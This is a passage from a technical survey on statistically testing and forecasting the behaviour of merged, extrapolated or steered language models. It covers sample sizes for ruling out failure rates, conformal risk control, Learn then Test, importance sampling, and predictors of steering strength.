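| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

A developer who checked only jailbreaks would call these merges a success. Choudhary and colleagues blame the failure on a difference in size, since the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the grading one in every layer. The two vectors were almost exactly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the failure didn't come from opposite directions. A follow-up test only partly supports their explanation. When they cut the refusal specialist's training data to match the grading specialist's, the average of the two still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly,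 and its refusal of jailbreaks fell to 58.8%.

The effect of merging on safety depends on which models are merged. Choudhary and colleagues describe 2024 work by Hammoud and others in which merging one misaligned model with aligned ones could make the result unsafe. Merging can also restore safety that a model lost in fine-tuning, which *SafeMERGE* (2025) does by merging only selected layers. With a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on school mathematics, the merged model was less harmful than the original chat model and slightly better at mathematics than the fine-tuned one.

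*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested merges of two instruction-tuned models, each with its own base model, at coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a toxicity test fell towards its level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper concludes that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model. The measurements are reassuring for those two models and tests, but they don't establish the general claim. The halfway merge of Qwen's base and coding models scored far below the base on ordinary benchmarks, and the arithmetic of merging doesn't rule out a similar dip in refusal.

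## Testing the extrapolated model directly

Counting failures in a sample of replies works as well at coefficient 2 as at coefficient 1. What the developer can conclude from the count depends on the sample size and on how they chose the prompts and the setting, and a small sample supports weaker conclusions than one might expect.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the polite customer-service model, at coefficient 2, promises a forbidden refund in a fraction p of its replies. The developer draws n emails at random from last month's, generates one reply to each and finds no such promise, assuming that the reviewer would recognise one. If the replies are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. For p = 1%, it falls to 5% or less when

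$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

Getting 299 replies without a failure rules out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being good.

For small p, the number of replies needed is about 3/p, so ruling out a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The last column of the table applies when the developer tests ten settings and picks the best, which takes more evidence, as explained below.

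| Failure rate to rule out | Clean replies, one setting | Clean replies per setting, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 52,981 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 5,298,315 |

The model has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would produce 299 clean replies only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. The developer can allow for bad luck by planning a larger test, since 473 replies with at most one failure also rule out a rate above 1%. But the developer has to choose the test size before seeing any results. A developer who aims for 299 clean replies and extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure would pass a model with a 1% failure rate 7.6% of the time.

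Each reply also has to be to a separately drawn email. Suppose the model always fails on 1% of emails and never on the rest. Ten replies to each of 30 emails give only a 26% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 95% for one reply to each of 299 emails.

### Picking the best of several settings

Now suppose the developer tests ten coefficients on 299 new emails each, and all ten have a true failure rate of 1%. Each has a 5% chance of producing no failures in its sample, so the chance that at least one produces none is about 40%. If the developer chooses a coefficient for that reason, it will still fail as often as the others.

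The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of settings. With ten settings, each must pass at 0.5%, which takes 528 clean replies because $\ln 0.005 / \ln 0.99 \approx 527.2$. The correction is valid even if the developer uses the same emails for every setting. The number of replies needed per setting grows slowly, reaching only 757 for a hundred settings.

Using separate data for tuning and testing often requires fewer replies. Testing ten settings with 528 replies each takes 5,280 replies. A developer could instead choose a coefficient from 100 replies at each setting and then test only that one on 299 new emails, for a total of 1,299 replies. The final test needs no correction because it covers only one setting. If that setting fails, trying the runner-up has to count as a second test.

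### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses the same data to choose a setting and to limit that setting's average risk, with no correction for the number of settings. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for settings that run from aggressive to cautious. Suppose a classifier scores each reply from the polite model for signs of a refund promise, and the company passes replies that score above a threshold to a person. A lower threshold is more cautious. The loss is 1 if a forbidden promise reaches the customer and 0 otherwise. For any one email, lowering the threshold can change the loss from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1.

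The developer collects n emails that played no part in training and computes the average loss $\hat R(c)$ at each level of caution c. The rule then picks the least cautious level that satisfies

$$\frac{n\hat R(c) + B}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the highest acceptable risk and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 999 emails and a limit of 1%, the rule allows nine failures, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%.

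To see why this works, suppose we also knew the losses for the next email. We could pick the least cautious level at which the average loss over all n + 1 emails is at most ε. If the order of the emails carries no information, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that level is at most ε. We don't know its losses, so the rule uses the worst possible value, B, instead. The resulting level is either the same or more cautious, and more caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen level is also at most ε.

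The guarantee is weaker than a 95% confidence bound because it averages over the calibration emails as well as future ones. It therefore needs only 99 clean emails for a limit of 1%, while a 95% confidence bound would need 299. With 999 emails, it allows nine failures, while a test at 95% confidence would allow only four. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the risk can exceed the limit for a particular calibration set, and that the guarantee doesn't hold separately for each kind of input.

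Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that outlines polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was within the limit, but a large share of the individual splits must have exceeded it.

### Risk that rises and then falls

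The last step of the proof fails if a more cautious setting can have a higher loss. This can easily happen with steering strength, because response curves bend once the output starts to degenerate. In Cao and colleagues' sweep with the insecure-code vector, the number of coherent harmful answers rose until α = 2.5, then fell to zero at α = 5.

Suppose a developer treats lower strengths as more cautious and sets a 10% limit on harmful answers. The rule picks the highest acceptable strength, α = 5, where almost nothing the model writes is coherent. Reducing the strength to 2.5 to get readable text would raise the share of harmful answers from zero to 37%, so the developer can't assume that a lower strength is safer.

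The formal guarantee also fails without the one-directional condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, again because a setting can pass calibration by luck. Suppose 1,000 settings each fail on 5% of emails, independently of one another, and the developer has 99 calibration emails and a limit of 1%. Any setting with no failures on those emails is acceptable. A given setting has only a 0.6% chance of this, but there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will have no failures. The chosen setting then fails on 5% of new emails, five times the limit.

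One repair replaces each loss with the worst loss on the same input at any equally or more cautious setting. In Cao and colleagues' sweep, a request that received a harmful answer at α = 2.5 would then also count as a failure at 3 and 5. If the unsteered model answered none of the requests harmfully, and we consider only α = 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 5, the rule would pick α = 2. Of the 313 requests, at most 28 failed at α = 1 or 2, and (28 + 1)/314 is 9.2%. The repair restores the guarantee but rules out every setting beyond the peak in risk, including any that are good.

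Newer methods replace the one-directional condition with a weaker one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) accepts an aggressive setting only if the average loss is within the limit there and at every more cautious setting. Its guarantee requires the result to be stable, meaning that replacing one calibration example wouldn't change it much. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also relies on stability, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the risk can exceed the limit. Stability is most doubtful where the response curve stays close to the limit over a wide range of settings, because a single example could then change the chosen setting substantially.

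Prinster and colleagues also use the method to decide how far a new model may depart from a safe one. They cap the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and its probability under the safe one. In the earlier example of the late parcel, training raised the probability of reply C, the forbidden refund, from 0.1% to 1%. A cap of 2 would hold it at about 0.2% and leave the other two replies almost unchanged. The researchers choose the cap by reweighting losses measured on the safe model's responses, so nobody has to deploy the new model first. The method is therefore partly a forecast, and it needs a safe model whose responses cover those the new model gives.

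### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids assumptions about the response curve by testing, separately for each setting, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds ε. The p-value is an upper limit on the probability of results at least as good as those observed if that hypothesis were true. For n clean replies it is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, the same expression as before. A more general formula covers losses between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a customer's questions left unanswered, and gives the same value when every loss is 0.

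With N settings and a permitted error δ, the Bonferroni version certifies every setting whose p-value is at most δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified settings have a risk within the limit. The developer can pick any of them, such as the one with the best politeness score, even if that score comes from the same data.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the developer has a good idea of which settings are safest. Fixed-sequence testing orders the settings before anyone looks at the data, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. It needs no correction because a bad setting can get a certificate only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

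For the polite model, the developer might test coefficients 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2, with 299 replies at each. If the first failure appears at 1.4, the developer can certify only 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, even if the replies at 2 would have been clean. This order works best if risk rises with the coefficient, but the guarantee holds however risk varies. If some coefficients might be safe beyond an unsafe range, the developer can start at two places and allow each a 2.5% error, but then each setting needs 368 clean replies.

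### When the model fails too often to certify

Calibration can't make a poor model safe without discarding some of its answers. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studied systems that score each answer's reliability and withhold answers that score below a threshold. The method tests thresholds from the strictest downwards and stops at the first that fails. This is fixed-sequence testing, not the conformal risk control named in the title, so it doesn't need risk to move in one direction as the threshold changes.

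Let μ be the model's error rate on all inputs, ε the highest acceptable error rate among released answers, and q the share of answers withheld. Even if every withheld answer is wrong, μ can be at most ε(1 − q) + q, so

$$q \ge \frac{\mu-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the polite model promises forbidden refunds in 5% of replies and the limit is 1%, the company must withhold at least 4% of replies. It must withhold more unless the score picks out only bad ones. In Kotte's tests, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights had an error rate of 24% when extracting names from news text, so a 10% limit would require withholding at least 15.6% of its answers. For the 3-billion-weight version, which had an error rate of 42%, the minimum was 35.6%. More data or a tighter bound can't lower this minimum, so if extrapolation has raised the error rate, the company needs a different coefficient or a better model.

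The choice of bound affects how much data a certificate needs. The simplest one Kotte tested, Hoeffding's, adds $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed average. With no observed failures, it needs 18,445 samples to rule out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence. The Bernstein bound uses the low variance in a clean sample and needs 862. The exact calculation needs 299 but applies only to pass/fail outcomes, whereas the other two also cover partial errors.

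Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, reliability score and error limit, with limits of at most 20%. The Hoeffding bound certified 51 of them, the Bernstein bound certified 72, and a method based on betting against the hypothesis certified 80. None of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on the main test data. Most of the others failed because the models made too many mistakes, with an average error rate of 80% on one set of questions. On extracting fields into a structured format, where the error rate was 3%, the models passed without withholding any answers.

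### How researchers choose strengths in practice

Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the usual choice of steering strength as ad hoc. Some recent experiments choose it more carefully. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge make a model less likely to agree with the user's stated opinion. They split 300 questions in half, used one half to choose among eight strengths for each vector, and measured the effect of the chosen strength on the other half. On Gemma 2 27B, the sceptic vector cut the share of agreeing answers by 9.6 percentage points from a baseline of 59.7%.

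Because many vectors were compared, the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni, was applied. The smallest of N p-values must be below δ/N, the next smallest below δ/(N − 1), and so on until one doesn't pass. The sceptic, judge and devil's-advocate vectors passed on both models in all three repeats. The strengths needed no separate correction because they were chosen on different questions from those used in these tests.

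However, that separation was incomplete. Kelkar and colleagues used the strength that won most often across five splits of the questions, so 12% to 15% of the test questions in each split had probably helped to choose the strength in another. They disclose this overlap but haven't measured its effect. Setting the test questions aside once, before any tuning, would have avoided it.

The selection rule was also based only on agreement. On Qwen 3 32B, some vectors at strengths of ±500 made the model repeat itself endlessly, and the rule apparently selected such a strength for a pacifist vector. Separate test data can show whether an effect is real, but evaluators will miss damage like this unless they also measure it.

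Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did set limits on such damage. Their system checks each token's activation while a model is writing. If the activation matches a pattern common in harmful responses, the system rotates it towards a similar but benign pattern. The strength sets the largest possible rotation, with a default of 0.5. They tried 0.75 and 1 on 200 harmful and 200 safe validation examples and allowed an increase only if it reduced harmful answers and met four conditions:

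- More than half of the three-word sequences in an average response were distinct.
- The average negative log-probability per token rose by at most 1 nat.
- The system edited at most 90% of tokens on average.
- At most 20 of the 200 safe responses went from passing a basic text-quality check to failing it.

The table shows the percentage of the harmful examples that still produced harmful answers.

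| Model and dataset | Strength 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Strength chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 41.0 | 30.0 | 21.0 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 10.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 54.0 | 34.0 | 25.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 25.0 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 0.75 |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 37.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 18.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

If harmful answers were the only criterion, a strength of 1 would have been chosen in every case. With the quality conditions added, a stronger setting passed in only two of the six cases. Those two settings gave 30.6% and 11.0% on separate test data, close to the 30.0% and 11.5% on the validation data.

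The conditions applied only to increases, though. In three of the four cases that kept the default, the default itself failed one of the conditions. The cut-offs also applied to observed counts, with no margin for sampling error. For Llama on S-Eval, 19 of the 200 safe responses broke at the chosen strength, just within the limit of 20. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

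Another option is to calibrate the decision whether to steer at all. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, did this for a robot controlled by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They steered it with words instead of a vector, using a second model that rewrites the instruction as the task proceeds. Because rewriting sometimes makes the robot do worse, they trained a predictor that uses the first image and the instruction to estimate how much rewriting would help, and steered only when the estimate was above a threshold.

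To set the threshold, they took the calibration cases in which steering did harm and sorted them from lowest to highest predicted benefit. For a limit of 10% and m harmful cases, the threshold is the value at position 0.9(m + 1), rounded up. With 19 cases, that is the 18th value. A new harmful case is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 10% chance of landing above the threshold. With fewer than nine harmful cases, the rule never allows steering.

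In simulation, steering went ahead in 38.9% of harmful cases with an uncalibrated threshold of zero and in 9.3% with the calibrated one. With a real robot arm, the share fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. Calibration only slightly reduced useful steering in simulation, from 70.2% to 67.8% of the cases where steering helped. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses conformal risk control for a related purpose, to limit how often a safety intervention changes a language model's output.

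The 10% limit applies to how often the robot is steered when steering would do harm. Harmful cases can still make up more than 10% of the cases in which it is steered. If steering would do harm in 80% of deployment cases, and the robot were steered in 10% of those and 68% of the rest, about 37% of the steered cases would be harmful.

### Changes that invalidate a test

All these guarantees cover only the population the developer sampled. Jeong and colleagues calibrated on the same kinds of altered scenes they tested on, and they limit their claim to such scenes. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't reduce that number. A monitor that withheld answers whenever it couldn't certify them stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers, but it also needed feedback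 on whether the withheld answers were correct. Kotte proves that a system that gets feedback only on the answers it releases can't guarantee a limit under arbitrary changes unless it releases nothing.

A small change in the inputs can raise the failure rate sharply. If a new kind of email makes up 5% of the total and the model always fails on it, a 1% failure rate becomes almost 6%. Similarly, a sample of plain harmful requests would not have revealed the loss of safety that Goyal and Daumé found on adversarial text.

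If the mix of inputs changes in a known way, the developer can reweight the old results. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to do this in conformal risk control, where each calibration example is weighted according to how much more or less common its kind has become. Suppose legal threats made up 10% of the calibration emails and now make up half of all emails. Each old threat gets a weight of 5, and each routine email a weight of 0.56. But a sample of 299 emails would contain only about 30 threats, and 30 replies without a failure can't rule out a 9% failure rate on threats. If the old sample contained no threats, reweighting can't help, and the developer needs new data.

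The steps within a long agent run aren't independent. An agent that misreads its task at the start may take 300 bad actions in a row. Ten clean runs of 300 steps contain 3,000 clean steps, but they only rule out a failure rate above 26% per run. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean runs, each starting fresh from a randomly drawn task. Even if the failure rate per step is only 0.1%, up to 30% of 300-step runs could contain a failure.

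Changing the coefficient invalidates these results, as it does the certificates for language-model judges. Even after lowering a setting, the developer needs to run a new test unless they have evidence that risk keeps falling as the setting is lowered.

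## Forecasting behaviour at an untested setting

A forecast uses measurements from the fitted range to predict behaviour outside it, which could spare a developer from testing every setting. It also requires an assumption about how behaviour continues past the last tested setting, however much data the developer has. Forecasting methods differ mainly in what they assume and in whether anyone can check those assumptions.

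### Two curves that fit the same data

Suppose the share of the polite model's replies that promise a forbidden refund rises linearly from 0.1% at λ = 0 to 0.5% at λ = 1. Above λ = 1, the share may continue along the same line, or it may exceed the line by 10(λ − 1)³ percentage points.

| λ | Straight curve | Bent curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
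| 1.5 | 0.7% | 1.95% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 10.9% |

The curves have the same value, slope and curvature at λ = 1, so there is no kink where they separate. Testing more settings between 0 and 1, or more replies at each, can't distinguish them. Replacing the 10 with another number would change the result at λ = 2 and fit the data equally well. As Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) explain in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, interpolation needs only ordinary assumptions such as smoothness, but extrapolation requires a further one.

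Real response curves can turn just as sharply. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered OLMo-2-7B, an open chat model, while it worked as an agent. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the effect of steering fell from 0.995 at a strength of 30 to −0.005 at 43. Anyone who had stopped testing at 30 could reasonably have expected the effect to level off. Coherence would have been a better warning, since only 23% of the outputs were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43.

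### What a limit on curvature buys

If a curve's slope can't change quickly, the curve can't move far from a straight line. Let f(λ) be the measured behaviour, and suppose the size of its second derivative never exceeds C between 1 and λ. After a distance t, the slope has changed by at most Ct. Adding up these changes gives

$$\big|f(\lambda) - f(1) - f'(1)(\lambda-1)\big| \;\le\; \frac{C}{2}(\lambda-1)^2.$$

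With C = 2 percentage points, the forecast for refunds is 0.7% ± 0.25 at λ = 1.5, 0.9% ± 1 at λ = 2 and 1.3% ± 4 at λ = 3. Doubling the distance from λ = 1 quadruples the possible error. If the company's limit is 1%, the forecast range stays within it at λ = 1.5 but could reach 1.9% at λ = 2. These ranges don't include sampling error. Extending a line through measurements at λ = 0 and λ = 1 multiplies any error in the second measurement by λ.

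C is hard to determine because it describes the part of the curve that nobody has measured. Pfister and Bühlmann propose estimating it from the fitted range, assuming that the curve's derivatives are no more extreme outside that range than inside it. The resulting bounds are valid whenever this assumption is true. But the measured part of both refund curves is straight, so the estimate of C would be zero. The method would then predict 0.9% at λ = 2 with no margin of error, even if the true figure were 10.9%.

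The assumption can also fail for ordinary curves. If the log-odds of a forbidden refund rise linearly with λ, as in the earlier weight extrapolation example, the share of forbidden refunds follows an S-curve and reaches 11% at λ = 3. The upper bound from the fitted range is too low there, at 4.7%, because the curvature at λ = 3 is about 16 times the highest value between 0 and 1. Many steering curves have this shape, so a flat start is weak evidence about the steep middle. A straight line in log-odds would have given the right answer here, but choosing that scale is also an assumption, and it would fail once the output degenerated.

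### Reweighting old samples

For reward weights, the λ formula supplies a much stronger assumption, because it specifies how the probability of every response changes. A developer can therefore use responses drawn at λ = 1 to estimate behaviour at another λ, a technique called importance sampling. Each response gets the weight

$$w(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda-1}.$$

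The estimated rate of a behaviour is the total weight of the responses that show it, divided by the total weight of all responses.

In the late-parcel example, a typical sample of 200 replies at λ = 1 contains 60 of the curt reply A, 138 of the good reply B and 2 of reply C, the forbidden refund. For λ = 2, each A has a weight of 0.5, each B 1.73 and each C 10. The weighted totals are 30, 239 and 20, so C's estimated share is 6.9%, which is correct.

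The more unequal the weights, the less information the sample provides. The usual measure is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which equals the actual sample size when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single response has nearly all the weight.

| Target λ | Weights of A, B and C | Effective share of the sample | Worth of 200 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5, 1.73, 10 | 66% | 133 |
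| 3 | 0.25, 2.99, 100 | 9.3% | 19 |
| 4 | 0.125, 5.17, 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.7 |

At λ = 4, the forecast depends almost entirely on how many Cs the sample happens to contain. The true share of C is 73.5%. The estimate is 58% from a sample with one C, 74% with two, and 85% with four.

The sample also has a 13% chance of containing no C, in which case the estimate is zero, because reweighting can't give weight to a response that was never drawn. The effective share calculated from such a sample would be about 71%, so the forecast would look as reliable as one based on 142 ordinary replies.

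Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampled one. Their result covers exponential families, which include the models given by the λ formula. For λ = 4 in the example, it gives about 18 samples. The effective share suggests a stricter standard, its reciprocal, which is 54 here. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) links the effective share to the χ² divergence, another measure of distance. The reciprocal of the share equals that divergence plus one. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the KL-based number is never larger than this reciprocal.

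Estimating a rare behaviour takes more samples. For a single response, another of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorems implies that the number needed is at least about one divided by the response's probability in the sampled distribution, so estimating C's share accurately takes at least about 100 samples. If C had a probability of one in a million at λ = 1, it would take about a million, however common C became at λ = 4.

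Long responses greatly increase the number of samples a forecast needs, because small differences at each token add up. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the sampled distribution consists of 100 independent choices with even odds, and the target has odds of 70 to 30 for each choice. The divergence is 8.2 nats, so the forecast needs roughly 3,700 samples. With 500 such choices, it would need nearly 10¹⁸. In the same example, the usual estimate of the forecast's error stayed fairly small even where the forecast was wrong.

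One suggested check is to measure what fraction of the total weight belongs to the largest single weight, averaged over many repeated samples. A figure below 1%, for example, would be a good sign. In one counterexample, a rare outcome, C, has a huge weight, but the check passes because almost no sample contains C. In the sample without C, the largest weight is only 0.7% of the total. Repeated sampling would soon reveal C if its probability were 1%, but not if it were one in a million.

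Reweighting is far more reliable over shorter steps in λ. Responses drawn at λ = 3 would have an effective share of 56% for a forecast at λ = 4, but drawing them means running the model at λ = 3, which extends the fitted range. Reweighting can also work for steering and weight extrapolation if the developer runs the new model on the old responses to recompute their probabilities. This avoids labelling new responses, but it still cannot account for responses missing from the sample.

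### Predictors from inside the model

Researchers have also looked for internal measurements that predict how a model will respond to steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the geometry of steering directions predicts how strongly one has to steer. They took directions from sparse autoencoders and looked for the lowest of eight strengths, from 0.25 to 20, that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. Before steering, they measured how closely each direction aligned with its 50 nearest neighbours in the autoencoder. Steering along one direction also pushes the model along similar ones, so a direction whose neighbours promote refusal should need less strength.

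Directions with close neighbours generally needed less strength. The strongest rank correlation between closeness and required strength was −0.55, for 73 directions in Gemma-2-9B. At the same layer of the 2-billion-weight version, it was −0.29. In pairs of one easy and one hard direction, the geometric measurements identified the easy one 61% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they explained at most 7% of the variation in required strength on held-out directions. A developer could use geometry to decide which directions to try first, but not to choose the strength.

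Even the ranking failed in some models and layers. The relationship disappeared near the end of the smaller Gemma model. In Qwen3-8B, geometry could not be used to rank the directions that worked, and the directions that never reached the threshold tended to have closer neighbours, the reverse of the expected pattern. The keyword search used to count refusals found only 57.5% of those that an independent judge identified, and at a strength of 20 it agreed with the judge only half the time. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work. These are worth testing because, if their explanation is right, a direction that pushes many neighbours may push some that are unrelated to refusal.

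Other studies report higher correlations for narrower measures of success. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared distance between the average activations with and without a trait by the scatter within each group. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, which they defined as the slope of a line fitted to multiple-choice scores against steering strength. Braun had similarly found, across 36 datasets, that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. But a slope can't show where a response curve bends, and Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't test whether the steered models still wrote fluently.

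In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the highest-scoring token was the right answer. Across 24 types of question and five models, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Accuracy in a model with 1.5 billion weights predicted the effect in one with 8 billion almost as well. All the questions had one-token answers, so these results don't cover the slow breakdown of a long response.

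Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, came closest to predicting that breakdown. They labelled 1.4 million steered responses from three models as under-steered, successful or over-steered, then trained a classifier to predict the label from activations during the first six tokens. It identified 87% to 93% of over-steered responses. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.7 for concepts it had never seen. Using the classifier to search for a working strength succeeded 98% as often as trying every strength, and generated 11% as many tokens. This is more a shorter test than a forecast, because the model still has to run at the strength being tested. They also tested the classifier on unseen concepts and prompts, but not on unseen strengths.

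### From chat to agents

A steering strength tuned in chat may be out of range when the same model works as an agent. Researchers have often summarised how steering transfers with a single gain, which is the steering effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same strength. Pinto tested whether one such number is enough by measuring full response curves in both settings, using 200 test items for each of eight combinations of model and steering goal. The agents received formatting instructions and dummy tools.

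The gain depended heavily on the strength at which Pinto measured it. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, and in one test of Qwen2.5-7B it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. In all five combinations that Pinto could score, the gain was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. A developer could therefore conclude from the same model that agents amplify steering or that they weaken it, depending on the strength tested.

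The main reason is that the curves shifted sideways. Llama reached half its full effect at a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent, with almost the same maximum. The gain is therefore close to zero at low strengths, where only the chat curve has started to rise, and close to 1 at high strengths, where both curves are near their maximum. Gemma-3-12B shifted the other way and reached half its effect as an agent at 62% of the strength it needed in chat. A single gain can't distinguish a sideways shift from a change in the size of the effect. The midpoint doesn't fully describe the change either, since three of the five pairs of curves also differed in shape.

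Pinto then tried to predict the shift in midpoint from measurements made before the model generated any text. The predictor had ranked the shifts perfectly across four models and then across five. Before measuring a new model, Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered the prediction that its shift would be positive, and a fitted line put it at +56 units of strength. The measured shift was −886. The prediction had required extrapolating the line more than 6,000 times beyond the range of its data, which Pinto had flagged in advance. A simpler rule with no fitted constants correctly predicted a negative shift.

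Billa's measure worked well within one setting but also failed to predict the shift. On four models, its squared error was about 313 times that of guessing the average. Billa never claimed that the measure would carry over from chat to agents, so this failure limits its use without contradicting the original results.

### Certificates for many edits at once

A mathematical proof can cover a huge number of altered models without the need to test each one. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) studies models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory. Its certificates for edits apply to the output matrix, which turns the last activations into token scores. The permitted edits reverse the sign of selected weights or set them to zero, in any combination.

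The proof compares the winning token's lead with the most that the edits could reduce it. Suppose the winner leads a rival by 3 points, and the edits can lower the winner's score by at most 1 and raise the rival's by at most 1.5. The edits can then close at most 2.5 points of the gap, so the rival cannot overtake the winner. If the same is true of every other token, the edits cannot change the prediction.

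For the model OLMoE-1B-7B, one certificate covers 27,550 weights, whose signs can be changed in 2^27,550 patterns. To extend the guarantee to new text, Eamaz and Soltanalian drew 8,192 fresh passages and checked whether any permitted pattern could change the required predictions for the few tokens after each passage. Four passages failed, giving an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.217% at 98.33% confidence. With coarser rounding of stored activations, six failed and the bound was 0.260%. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a certificate covering 21,874 weights gave bounds of 0.121% and 0.292%.

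These results fall far short of certifying a large steering vector or weight change. The edits are chosen because they leave predictions unchanged, whereas developers raise a coefficient to change them. A steering vector in an earlier layer also changes the activations that reach the output matrix, and therefore the leads the proof depends on. Even much milder changes can matter. In a GPT-2 experiment, 50,623 sign changes were safe at one level of rounding for stored activations, but only 38,783 of them were safe at all five levels tested.

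The same reasoning does apply to mixing two models token by token, because the mixed logits change linearly with λ. Suppose that at some position the starting model scores "sorry" 5 points above "refund", and the trained model scores it 2 points above. The lead at λ is 5 − 3λ, which stays positive until λ is about 1.67. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a developer can repeat this calculation for each token in a reply against every alternative, and find the range of λ in which the reply stays the same. This guarantee covers only replies that extrapolation doesn't change.

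### Testing a forecast

To test a forecast fairly, the developer should settle it before collecting the data used to judge it. That means writing down the behaviour to measure, the formula and its constants, the settings to check, the number of replies, and the size of error that would count as failure. The best-of-n forecast by Gao and colleagues passed such a test, while Pinto's forecast failed one.

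The held-out settings have to lie beyond every setting used to make the forecast, and far enough beyond for a wrong forecast to show. Randomly holding out points between 0 and 1 tests only interpolation, so both refund curves would pass. At λ = 1.25, the curves predict 0.60% and 0.76%, and telling them apart reliably would take around 16,000 replies. At λ = 2, 50 replies are enough, because they would include three or more forbidden refunds about 1% of the time if the straight curve is right and 92% of the time if the bent one is.

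A forecast should also beat a trivial alternative, such as predicting no change. The score for predicting merge collapse, for example, was right only somewhat more often than a rule that always predicts a harmless merge. If the developer plans to use the forecast on new models, they also need to hold out some models, since perfect results on five models didn't help Pinto with the sixth.

Passing at λ = 1.5 is better evidence that a model will pass at λ = 1.75 than at λ = 3, and only for the behaviour that the developer measured. For rare failures, confirming a predicted limit on the failure rate takes as many replies without a failure as establishing that limit with no forecast. Forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding which settings to test fully.

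## When the measuring instrument is out of range

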